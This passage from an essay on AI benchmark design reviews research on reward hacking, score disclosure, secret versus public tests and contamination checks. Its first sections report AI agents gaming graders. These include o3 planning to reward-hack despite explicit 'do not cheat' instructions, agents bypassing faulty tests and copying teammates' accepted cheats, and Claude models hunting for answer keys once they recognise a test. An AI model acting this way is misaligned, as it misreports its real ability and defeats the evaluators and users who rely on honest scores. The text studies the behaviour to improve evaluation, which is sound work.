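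Performance on the hidden recordings improved a great deal. On the two main parts of the score, finding the verses and dividing the text, the average error was 0.085 for Codex and 0.121 for Claude. Codex, which had memorized answers in the first study, thus had the better general method, contrary to the researchers' expectations. It did worse on the full score only because one of its runs mistook a recording of something else for recitation. The hidden test had just two recordings that weren't recitation, and that one mistake added 0.5 to the run's error.

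The best program had a hidden error of 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the software that people had developed over months, and it has since replaced that software in the product. The tenfold gap somewhat overstates the agent's improvement, partly because the old software misjudged one of the two recordings without recitation. Without that component of the error, the old software's error was about 0.26, roughly three times the agent's. The researchers also chose the winning program by its hidden score. Even so, the agent made a real improvement while working from a visible score.

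More feedback eventually stopped helping, though. Two Codex runs did 20 and 22 experiments and reduced their training error below 0.01. The third did eight and stopped at 0.045, yet all three had errors between 0.079 and 0.088 on the main parts of the hidden test. The extra optimization seems to have neither helped nor hurt here, whereas in the earlier reward-model experiments too much optimization eventually reduced true quality.

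### When the scoring rule is visible

In June 2025, the independent testing organization METR published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which includes an early observation about visible scoring rules. OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where the model could see the entire scoring function, which implies a rate of about 30%. METR suggested that seeing the function made it easier to bypass and might also have prompted the model to consider doing so.

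METR cautioned that the RE-Bench tasks might also be harder and that the two sets used different scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools. The search for cheating also differed. On HCAST, another AI model flagged suspicious runs for people to check. On RE-Bench, people inspected unusually high scores and then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating. This reading found many failed attempts to cheat that a search for high scores would have missed. The factor of 43 therefore can't measure the effect of showing a model its scoring rule.

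Later tests make it more plausible that difficulty is part of the explanation. Rogero describes a 2026 benchmark on which models that had not cheated on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions, and says that METR found something similar. Models also cheat on tasks without visible scoring code. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested frontier models in eight varied settings, some of which had nothing to do with coding, and found that all of them gamed the specification, Grok 4 most often.

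Agents can also obtain information that evaluators meant to withhold, and Rogero cites two cases. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden set of tests. The same month, the software company Cursor published an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. An AI auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from finding a known fix.

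An experiment from November 2026 comes closer to isolating the effect of the scoring rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed. The instructions forbade code that merely got past the faulty test. Of the agents running GPT-5.6 Luna and working alone, 7% violated these instructions. When one added sentence told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 did. Among agents that worked in teams without the sentence and had not yet seen any teammate's work, 4 of 68 did. Telling an agent how its work would be judged was therefore enough to produce a good deal of cheating, at least when honest work was bound to fail.

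Vaid's agents broke an explicit rule, and METR had also found that instructions did little to stop o3 from reward hacking. On one RE-Bench task, METR ran the model 20 times with each of several added instructions and recorded how often its first response described a plan to reward-hack.

| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to reward-hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
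| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

Differences of two or three runs in 20 could easily be chance. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the behaviour. METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no each time.

The ban that worked for Chen and colleagues named the labels and the forbidden uses, while METR's instructions were general. A specific rule probably leaves a model less room for interpretation. But the models and tasks also differed, and Vaid's results suggest that even a clear rule is less effective when another part of the prompt rewards breaking it.

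### How training can make score-seeking a habit

Agents might exploit a score only because the task in front of them invites it. Training could also give them a general tendency to look for whatever earns a high score. In reinforcement learning, behaviour that tends to earn more reward becomes more common, even if developers never wanted it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution. In its standard form, with reward in place of reproductive success and assuming that selection is the only cause of change, the equation is

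Δz̄ = cov(r, z) / r̄

where z̄ is the average level of a trait, r is the reward for an attempt and r̄ is the average reward. In a test on a model's internal features, the initial correlation between a feature and reward was a guide to whether that feature would become stronger or weaker, but a poorer guide to how much.

Suppose a model reasons about what its grader rewards in 1% of attempts, and that those attempts earn an average reward of 0.6 while the others earn 0.5. After one round of selection, their share rises to 1.2%. If the advantage lasted, the odds of such reasoning would grow by a fifth each round, and after 26 rounds it would appear in more than half of attempts.

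Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common. The framework is meant to let researchers test arguments about these pressures, which had mostly been qualitative. Identifying the pressure behind an unwanted trait would let developers change the cause instead of punishing each case they notice.

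It is less obvious why training should favour a general interest in the grader over many separate tricks. *Physics of RL* hypothesises, based on a toy mathematical model, that reward-seeking is more likely to emerge when training is more varied. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Ordinary work starts with a weight of 1, a trick that works on only one kind of task starts at 0.1, and reasoning about the grader, which works on every kind, starts at 0.001. Each round of training multiplies the weights of the trick and grader reasoning by 1.2 wherever they earn extra reward.

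After 40 rounds on one kind of task, the trick dominates and grader reasoning accounts for only 1% of attempts. If developers spread the 40 rounds over ten kinds of task, each with its own trick, each trick gets only four rounds of reinforcement, while grader reasoning still gets all 40 and accounts for about 55% of attempts. The numbers are invented, and a real model may not carry a habit over so fully between kinds of task. But the example shows why adding more kinds of training tasks might not remove the problem.

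Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this habit in versions of o3 from different stages of a training run. The run had focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The difficulty was that a model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to do what its developer wants will behave identically as long as the two agree. The researchers therefore created disagreement. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which, for example, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. The measure of reward-seeking was the difference

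R(grader prefers f, users prefer not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, users prefer f)

where f is a feature such as a coding style and R is how often the model uses it. A positive difference means that the model sides with the grader. This method changed what the models believed about the scoring rule without showing them a current score or any labels.

In one test, a model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also sided more with the grader on style, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Preferences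 between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, before and after training it to reward-hack. The average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, which suggests that learning to cheat on tests makes a model more responsive to graders in general.

It is still uncertain whether ordinary training usually has this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the finding with Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a small course project, and o3 may well have had much more reinforcement learning. But the result is a reason not to assume that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker.

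Cheating may also depend on the model expecting a grade. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts how Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the most flawed tasks they could find. It cheated readily on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the regular model when there was no grading, benchmark or hacking. But it would do things it otherwise refused if the researchers said they would grade it and made a grader clearly visible.

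Good habits may spread similarly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*, OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and openness about reasoning. The model improved on 44 of 53 evaluations covering reward hacking, deception, health and other subjects. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on reward hacking evaluations.

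Models sometimes recognize tests, so a model may behave as though it is being scored even when the score is hidden. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that chose what users wanted because it expected graders to reward that answer. Rogero cites 18 runs of a web-research benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and then tried to find the answer key, succeeding twice.

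### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in teams, where they can see which of their teammates' work passed. Vaid gave teams a shared record of each member's code from the previous round, labelled accepted if it had passed the tests and rejected if not. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for agents running GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, and more than tripled it for GPT-5.6 Terra, to 58%.

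An agent that sees an accepted cheat learns how to get past the test and that the system will let it. Both seem to matter. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record noted that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. Catching a cheat therefore gives limited protection if other agents can still read it.

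Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of the time compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes. All the models had fixed weights, so the increase in cheating came from what the agents read, not from further training.

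Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours but not whether the system had accepted it. One agent in each network cheated by design. In the three rounds after agents first responded to its code, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

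Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In the networks, the cheating rate was 12% with warnings and 30% without them. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after a second. But when the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

These rates come from problems where honest code always failed a test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Cheating might spread much less in ordinary work, where a correct solution usually passes. Models also differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in another study, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one model's good record is weak evidence about other models from the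 same developer.

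## How much of a score to disclose

An evaluator who expects developers and AI agents to optimize for a score can tell them less about it. This makes the score harder to raise without real improvement, but also harder for anyone but the evaluator to check. The options range from disclosing nothing to publishing the whole test.

| Disclosed | What the scored party can learn | What outsiders can check |
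|---|---|---|
| Nothing | At most, that a test exists | Nothing |
| Pass or fail | Whether it cleared the threshold | Which systems passed |
| Rounded score | Roughly where it stands, and whether a large change helped | Large differences between systems |
| Exact score | Whether a small change helped | The ranking and, given the number of items, whether a gap could be chance |
| Scores by category | Where it is weak, and which categories are easiest to raise | Whether a good total hides a bad result |
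| The rule | What earns points, including behaviour that has little to do with the construct | Whether the rule is sensible and treats everyone alike |
| The items | The questions, and often the answers | Whether the items are sound and the score is reproducible |

Pass-or-fail results, rounded scores and exact scores differ mainly in how fast they reveal the answers. If a test has 10,000 yes/no items with unpredictable answers, its answer key contains 10,000 bits of information. A pass-or-fail result conveys at most one bit, a score rounded to a whole percentage at most 6.7 bits (log₂ 101), and an exact score at most 13.3 bits (log₂ 10,001). Even a perfectly efficient contestant would therefore need about 750 exact scores, 1,500 rounded ones or 10,000 pass-or-fail results to recover the whole key, while publishing the items with their answers reveals it at once. Gaining a few points takes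 far fewer attempts, which is why the Ladder algorithm shows a new score only after a clear improvement.

The order is only rough, because an evaluator can publish the rule without giving anyone a score. An evaluator can also disclose different amounts to different people, for example the items to an auditor, category scores to developers and only the total to the public.

### Why hiding the rule can help

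In 1830, Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates should not know which parts of their field an examination would cover, so that they would have to study all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, cite Bentham and work out when his argument holds. They also describe how American law schools have responded to the published formula that *U.S. News* uses to rank them by creating jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures.

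In their model, an employer wants a worker to put effort into two tasks and values a balance between them. The worker finds one task easier, but only the worker knows which. For a worker who prefers the first task, the cost of effort is

½(e₁ + λe₂)²

where e₁ and e₂ are the efforts on the two tasks and λ, which is greater than 1, is how much harder the worker finds the second. If pay rises in a straight line with performance on each task and the worker knows the rates, the worker will normally do only the task that pays more for the trouble.

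The employer could restore the balance by paying λ times as much for the harder task, but doesn't know which task that is. Letting the worker choose between two contracts doesn't help either, since the worker will choose the one that pays more for the easier task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of published contracts of this kind can get both types of worker to do both tasks.

The employer can do better by announcing that a coin toss, held after the work is finished, will decide which task pays more. Suppose a worker has 10 units of effort, and each point takes 1 unit on the first task and 1.25 on the second. If both tasks pay equally, the worker scores 10 points on the first and ignores the second. If the coin toss instead decides which single task pays, the same choice earns either 10 or nothing, an average of 5, while scoring 4.4 on each task earns 4.4 for certain. A worker who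 cares only about average pay will still specialize, but one who dislikes risk enough will split the effort.

Hiding the weights therefore works only on someone who dislikes risk, and the employer must pay more to compensate for it. Ederer and colleagues prove that a transparent scheme is better if the worker has no private information about the tasks, if the worker's dislike of risk is too weak to produce effort on both tasks, or if the employer doesn't value balance enough. The opaque scheme is better when, for example, the worker only slightly prefers one task. These results apply to pay that rises linearly with performance. A more complicated published scheme could match the coin toss at lower cost, but Ederer and colleagues argue that it would be hard to describe and understand.

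It is unclear whether AI developers dislike risk in this way. A company that fears one embarrassing result at a product launch might prepare for every test it could face. But if only first place brings in customers, a company may prefer to gamble, because an even chance of first place is worth more to it than a guaranteed third place.

### An experiment with people in Kenya

Some of the best direct evidence on the harms of disclosure comes from an experiment on people, reported in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020). The researchers worked with the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi to recruit 1,557 Kenyan adults who owned smartphones. They built an app that imitated those of digital lenders, which decide whom to lend to based on how people use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they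 paid people according to what the app predicted about them. One message offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app predicted that the person was a high earner. Others offered rewards for using the phone like an intelligent person or a very active phone user.

The researchers first surveyed the participants to learn the true answers and recorded how they used their phones when nothing depended on it. In other weeks, they paid randomly chosen people to change one behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text sent, which showed how easily people could change it. Finally, they randomly assigned each person a target, such as high income, and one of two scoring rules. Some people learned only the target and the reward, while others also saw how much each behaviour counted and had a calculator to try out changes.

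Both rules added up a few behaviours, such as the number of outgoing calls, with a weight on each. The standard rule used the weights that best fitted people's ordinary behaviour. The robust rule used the weights that would fit best after people had responded to them. With a single behaviour, and leaving aside a penalty that kept both rules simple, the two rules minimize

standard: Σ (y − β₀ − βx)²

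robust: Σ (y − β₀ − β(x + γβ/c))²

where y is the truth about a person, x is the person's ordinary behaviour, β is the weight and β₀ is a constant. The extra term γβ/c is the change in behaviour that the rule itself causes. It is larger when the weight is high, when the behaviour is cheap to change (a low c) and when the person is good at gaming (a high γ). As in Frankel and Kartik's model, the damage comes from differences in gaming ability. The researchers estimated that someone at the 90th percentile found gaming 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

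Texts were much easier to change than calls, with an estimated c of 0.035 for outgoing texts and 0.591 for outgoing calls. The standard rule for income added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. By the formula, a person with a γ of 1 would make about one more call and send 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule still added 0.542 cents for each outgoing call but deducted only 0.107 cents for each outgoing text, so the same person would send only three fewer texts. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts.

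The table gives the typical error in the payments, averaged over the three targets.

| Rule | Error when secret | Error when disclosed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $4.00 | $4.93 | 23% |
| Robust | $3.80 | $4.31 | 13% |

The researchers found that disclosing the standard rule raised its error by about 23%. Replacing a secret standard rule with a disclosed robust one raised error by about 8%, from $4.00 to $4.31. The 8% figure is the relevant one for a lender that now keeps a standard rule secret and is considering whether to publish a robust one. Disclosure raised the robust rule's own error by 13%.

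The percentages are imprecise because there were only 216 to 252 weeks of individual data for each disclosed rule and 230 for each secret one. The rules also predicted poorly to begin with, since three behaviours explained about 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% of the variation in intelligence. The figures come from the 2020 version of the paper, since revised as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

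People who tried to look like high earners without knowing the rule seem to have been guessing. On average, they made fewer calls and sent more texts, the reverse of what high earners did, though these changes were small enough to be due to chance. This confusion is harmless for a lender but may be a loss for an AI evaluator, because a developer that doesn't know what a test rewards can't direct its honest work there either.

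A common alternative is to keep the rule secret and refit it whenever people learn to game it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this in an example they chose to show how standard methods can fail. The standard rule's squared error was 0.27 before people responded and 3,961 afterwards. Refitting once reduced it to 626, and reaching 2.0 took about a thousand refits. The robust rule's error was 1.9 from the start.

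An AI evaluator could borrow the method by giving less weight to measures that developers can easily raise. It would first need to estimate how hard each measure is to raise, perhaps by asking experts. In a survey of 177 people, including researchers and online workers, predictions of this difficulty had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured difficulty, though respondents thought gaming was easier than it was. The method would also discourage real improvements that happen to be easy, a drawback it shares with Frankel and Kartik's advice to give a score less weight.

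### Rewarding tasks the evaluator does not know about

The employer in the coin-toss model can measure both tasks and hides only their weights. AI evaluators often don't know about every task that matters. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how an evaluator could still reward developers for working on the tasks it has missed.

In their game, F is the set of all tasks that matter to society, and |F| is the number of them. The evaluator wants a model with a high average score over F, weighted by how much each task matters, but knows only some of the tasks. The developer knows a different set, perhaps a larger one, because it has private tests. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and calculate the score. The developer, which wants only a high score, then chooses a model, and the evaluator draws the tasks and publishes the result.

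If the evaluator always uses the same published tasks, the developer's reward depends only on those tasks. Truong and colleagues prove that no such test can guarantee the best outcome for society unless it covers every task. Their proof adds one important task outside the test, on which a different model does best. The developer has no reason to choose that model. This is a worst case. If abilities rise together, as Zhu found across twelve benchmarks, work on the published tasks will also improve many others.

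Now suppose the developer commits to a model, and the evaluator then draws one task at random from those it knows. The developer doesn't know which tasks those are, so its best choice is the model with the highest average score over all the tasks it thinks might come up. These can include tasks the evaluator doesn't know.

For example, suppose that coding, mathematics and safety matter equally, that the evaluator doesn't know about the safety task, and that a developer can choose any three skill levels whose squares add up to 1. If the evaluator publishes its test of coding and mathematics, the developer sets both skills at 0.71 and safety at zero, so the average over all three is 0.47. If the test is secret and the developer thinks safety is half as likely to be tested as each of the others, it chooses 0.67 for coding and mathematics and 0.33 for safety. The average rises to 0.56, close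 to the maximum of 0.58, even though the evaluator never tests safety.

Truong and colleagues prove that the loss compared with the best possible model is at most 4B times the distance between the developer's beliefs about the test and society's needs. B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. The loss is zero if the developer believes the test covers everything that matters in the right proportions.

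The method therefore relies on developers overestimating the evaluator. A developer that correctly guesses that the evaluator has overlooked safety will go back to ignoring safety. The method also relies on diminishing returns, which in the example come from the limit on the sum of squares. If gaining a point in coding always meant losing a point in safety, a developer that cared only about its expected score would work only on the task most likely to count towards it.

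### How secrets leak, and how fast to replace them

A score based on one random task is very noisy. With k tasks, the variance of the score falls to about σ²/k, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's scores across tasks. But the developer then sees k of the evaluator's tasks in every round, and after t rounds it has seen m = kt. Truong and colleagues assume that its beliefs start out matching society's needs and move towards what it has seen, with a weight of m/(m + |F|) on the evidence. The loss is then at most

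4B · m / (m + |F|)

With 1,000 tasks in F and 10 shown per round, the upper limit on the loss is 0.36B after 10 rounds and passes B after 34. No loss can exceed B, so the formula becomes uninformative once m is more than about a third of |F|. Only the upper limit approaches 4B over time, though the paper describes the loss itself as doing so.

The evaluator can counter the leak by changing its test. It might learn what the test is missing from users who report failures or from an audit of the languages and skills it covers. The correction rate ρ is the share of the test that it shifts towards such gaps in each round. What the developer has learned goes out of date after about 1/ρ rounds, so its useful knowledge levels off at about k/ρ tasks. Truong and colleagues add the noise in the score to a limit on what the developer can exploit, leaving out the constant 4B:

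L(k) = σ²/k + k / (ρ|F| + k)

The sum is smallest at

k* = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ)

provided that ρ|F| is greater than σ². With |F| = 1,000 and σ = 1, a correction rate of 0.1 gives k* = 100/(10 − 1), or about 11 tasks per round. A rate of 0.01 gives 10/(3.16 − 1), or about 5. Over this range, an evaluator that updates its test faster can afford to show more of it.

The relationship reverses for very slow evaluators. With the same |F| and σ, k* is lowest, at 4, when the correction rate is 0.004, and it rises as the rate falls further. At 0.001 or below, the evaluator should use as many tasks as it can, because the developer will learn the test anyway and the evaluator may as well have an accurate score.

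These numbers are a rough guide at best. The formula adds a variance to a loss in score, so the result depends on the units of the score and on how much the evaluator minds noise compared with misdirected effort. If scores run from 0 to 1, for instance, σ cannot exceed 0.5, so k* is at most about 5 at a correction rate of 0.1.

Truong and colleagues tested the model in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They used the answers of 48 AI systems to 13,542 items to estimate eight underlying skills and how much each item drew on them. They then made a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew 90 of these, all requiring only four of the skills. A simulated developer divided a fixed budget among the eight skills.

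In a single round, the random test led to a nearly ideal division if the developer knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks. The published test fell short no matter how many tasks it included. Over 200 rounds with no correction, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator showed more tasks. At correction rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the loss rose and then fell.

The formula for k* was less accurate. It gave 9.7 when the best number of tasks in the simulation was 3, and 11.5 when the best number was 34, though in the second case a wide range of values did almost as well.

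The simulation involved no real developers, so it shows what follows from the model's assumptions, not how companies behave. The researchers acknowledge that developers' beliefs are hard to measure, that engineering difficulties may slow exploitation, and that evaluators may struggle to add tasks quickly. HELM, a large collection of language model benchmarks, added only about 20 tasks in five years. The model also assumes that developers really improve at whatever the evaluator tests, so it doesn't cover memorized answers. Still, the worst policy in the simulation was to show many tasks and update rarely, and the researchers note that many public benchmarks are run this way.

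### The case for openness

The argument for secrecy assumes that the evaluator is competent and honest. If outsiders can't see a test, they have to trust that its items are correct and that nobody has had special access to them.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI has kept mostly private, illustrates both concerns. Epoch estimated at the original release that 7% of the problems had errors, according to *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. A later audit found errors in 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the revised version of June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Scores rose across the board, but models' rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The errors had therefore been more misleading for people who wanted to know how much mathematics AI could do than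 for people choosing between models.

Outside mathematicians might have found the errors sooner if they had been able to read the problems. But publication doesn't guarantee this, since defects in SWE-bench Verified remained for a year and a half while the benchmark was public. Testing strong models can also expose errors in a private benchmark. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch found faults in two problems while evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro and gave several models credit they had wrongly been denied.

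In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for coding benchmarks. Each score would come with the results of a manual review, any requirements that the tests depend on but that are missing from the tasks, the checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. An evaluator could publish most of this while keeping the items private.

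Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE (Internal), up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and no information about what the test contained or how anyone had checked it. Such a test might be excellent, and competitors can't train on it, but the public can't tell whether it measures anything useful.

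Openness also puts developers on a more equal footing. If the test is public, a small company can check its model before submitting it and challenge a score that looks wrong. People judged by an algorithm also have a claim to know how it works. Björkegren and colleagues cite European data protection law, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. This argument is weaker for AI companies, which choose to compete on benchmarks and can usually protect their own interests.

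### FrontierMath and OpenAI

A private test can be less fair than a public one if one competitor has seen it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, but Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this and did not have that permission when it announced the benchmark in November 2024. Epoch AI revealed the partnership when OpenAI was about to announce o3's results. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was involved.

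A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement, and Epoch set out its terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the statements and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was withholding. Epoch could test any company's models but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with others.

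The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the benchmark's problems. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch conceded that it should have pushed harder to be open about the partnership from the start.

A developer could keep a promise not to train on the problems and still use them to gain an advantage over competitors. It could run many versions of a model on them and keep the best, or use the results to decide which other mathematics to train on.

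The problems Epoch held back can be used to check for such an advantage. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1–3, the main set, and to 28 of the 48 in the harder Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the results for GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Model and problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where it did not |
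|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen, the opposite of what privileged access would produce. Epoch saw no evidence of overfitting in the GPT-5.2 Pro result, and neither difference for GPT-5.4 Pro was statistically significant. But with only 53 withheld solutions in Tiers 1–3, the 10-point gap there has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the data can't rule out a considerable advantage. The two groups of problems may also differ in difficulty. Running a competitor's model on both groups would help separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of access.

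Any advantage OpenAI had was not decisive, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place after the June 2026 revision, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The main harm was to trust, because nobody could properly judge o3's result without knowing who had access to the test.

### Compromises between secrecy and openness

One compromise is to keep the items secret until a round of testing is over and then publish them. Outsiders can then check how the evaluator reached the old scores, and developers can't train on the new items, though they can still train for the task by practising on the old ones. The evaluator needs a new set of items for every round, which is realistic for short programming exercises but much less so for FrontierMath, where a typical problem takes a specialist hours to solve and the hardest take days. Because of the delay, outsiders also find errors only after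 people have used the scores.

Another option is to publish the scoring rule and a few examples while keeping most items private. FrontierMath now publishes its prompt, its evaluation code and 12 of its 338 problems. Outsiders can see what counts as a correct answer and how long a model may work on a problem, and developers can make sure their models don't fail because of the format.

A small sample can expose a badly flawed test. If 42% of a benchmark's items have errors, the chance that 12 items drawn at random include none is only about 0.1%. Reviewers would still have to recognize the errors, which in FrontierMath were often small. The sample has to be random because an evaluator that picks its own examples would probably pick good ones. An outside auditor could draw the sample and review it in confidence, so that the items could still be used for testing.

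In a third arrangement, an independent custodian holds the whole test and runs it for every developer on the same terms. Epoch AI already does much of this job for FrontierMath, but the benchmark's funder is one of the companies it ranks. To be fully independent, the custodian would need money from elsewhere, or at least from several competitors, and would have to give them all the same access. Publishing the funding and access terms from the start takes almost no effort and would have avoided most of the trouble over o3.

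A custodian can't keep test items secret indefinitely. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the custodian has to send the items there and trust the developer not to keep them. Each test therefore reduces the items' secrecy, much as each round does in Truong and colleagues' game, so the custodian still needs a supply of new items.

In some fields, evaluators don't need a secret answer key. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 math problems that were unsolved in August 2026. Epoch stated them in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, so the evaluator can publish every problem and the whole scoring rule without giving away an answer. A model could still benefit from an overlooked paper. In a preliminary analysis of GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to one FrontierMath Tier 4 problem, Epoch found that the model appeared to have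 used a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, as a shortcut. Each problem also loses much of its value as a test once someone publishes a solution. The approach suits mathematics and some programming, where a computer can verify an answer that nobody knew in advance, but not tasks such as writing a report, where someone has to judge the result.

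## Testing whether a score still predicts what matters

Users of any test, secret or public, need to know whether its score still means what they think it means. An evaluator can check this by giving the same models new items, comparing the score with scores from other tests, or testing whether it predicts results that people care about for their own sake. Each check takes more work than the one before it and supports a stronger conclusion.

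### Fresh items of the same kind

A model that has memorized a test's items, or whose developer has fitted it to them, should do worse on new items made in the same way. The best-known check of this kind is ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' 2019 test set. Models' accuracy was 11% to 14% lower on it than on the original ImageNet test set, but their ranking stayed the same. Most of the drop came from how the researchers chose the new images, not from models having been fitted to the old ones.

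The researchers wanted the new images to be as hard as the old ones, so they asked online workers which images showed a given object and chose new images that workers selected about as often as the old ones. When they used only the images that workers selected most often, the loss disappeared. A modest difference in clarity was therefore enough to account for the loss.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Logan Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the difference to chance errors in matching the new images to the old ones. Only a few workers had judged each image, so some unclear images got high marks by luck. The new images came from a pool that was less clear on average, so their high marks were more likely to be luck. This made the new test harder than its marks suggested, just as the top scorer on a noisy test is usually worse than its score. Correcting for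 this left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI repeated the experiment with language models. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had been on the internet for years, so they commissioned about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k. The new problems matched the old ones in how many people could solve them, how many steps they took and how large the answers were. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and several model families did worse at nearly every size, while the leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Because the models ranged from very weak to nearly perfect, losses of this size could reorder models with similar scores but left the broad ranking intact. Models that assigned higher probability to the text of the old problems also tended to lose more, which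 suggests that memorization was part of the cause.

Evaluators can build this check into a test from the start by writing one pool of items and keeping part of it private. The inflation gap, the public score minus the private score, then estimates how much exposure has raised the public score. *GIM* (2026), a test whose tasks each combine several cognitive skills, uses this design. Across 47 model configurations, ability estimates from the public and private parts correlated at about 0.97. The median difference was well below the typical standard error, and no model stood out as doing better on the public part. Public and private scores on *GreekMMLU* (2026), a multiple-choice test in Greek, correlated at about 0.99.

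These results are good evidence that exposure hasn't changed the rankings on either test, but a correlation can't rule out inflation that all models share. If exposure had added ten points to every public score, the correlation would not change. Ability estimates can hide shared inflation too, because items that every model has memorized will look easy if an evaluator estimates difficulty from the same models' answers.

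A gap can also appear by chance. If a model solves 70% of items on average, the difference between its scores on two random sets of 500 items has a standard error of √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.9 points, so a gap of 5 points would be within the usual 95% margin.

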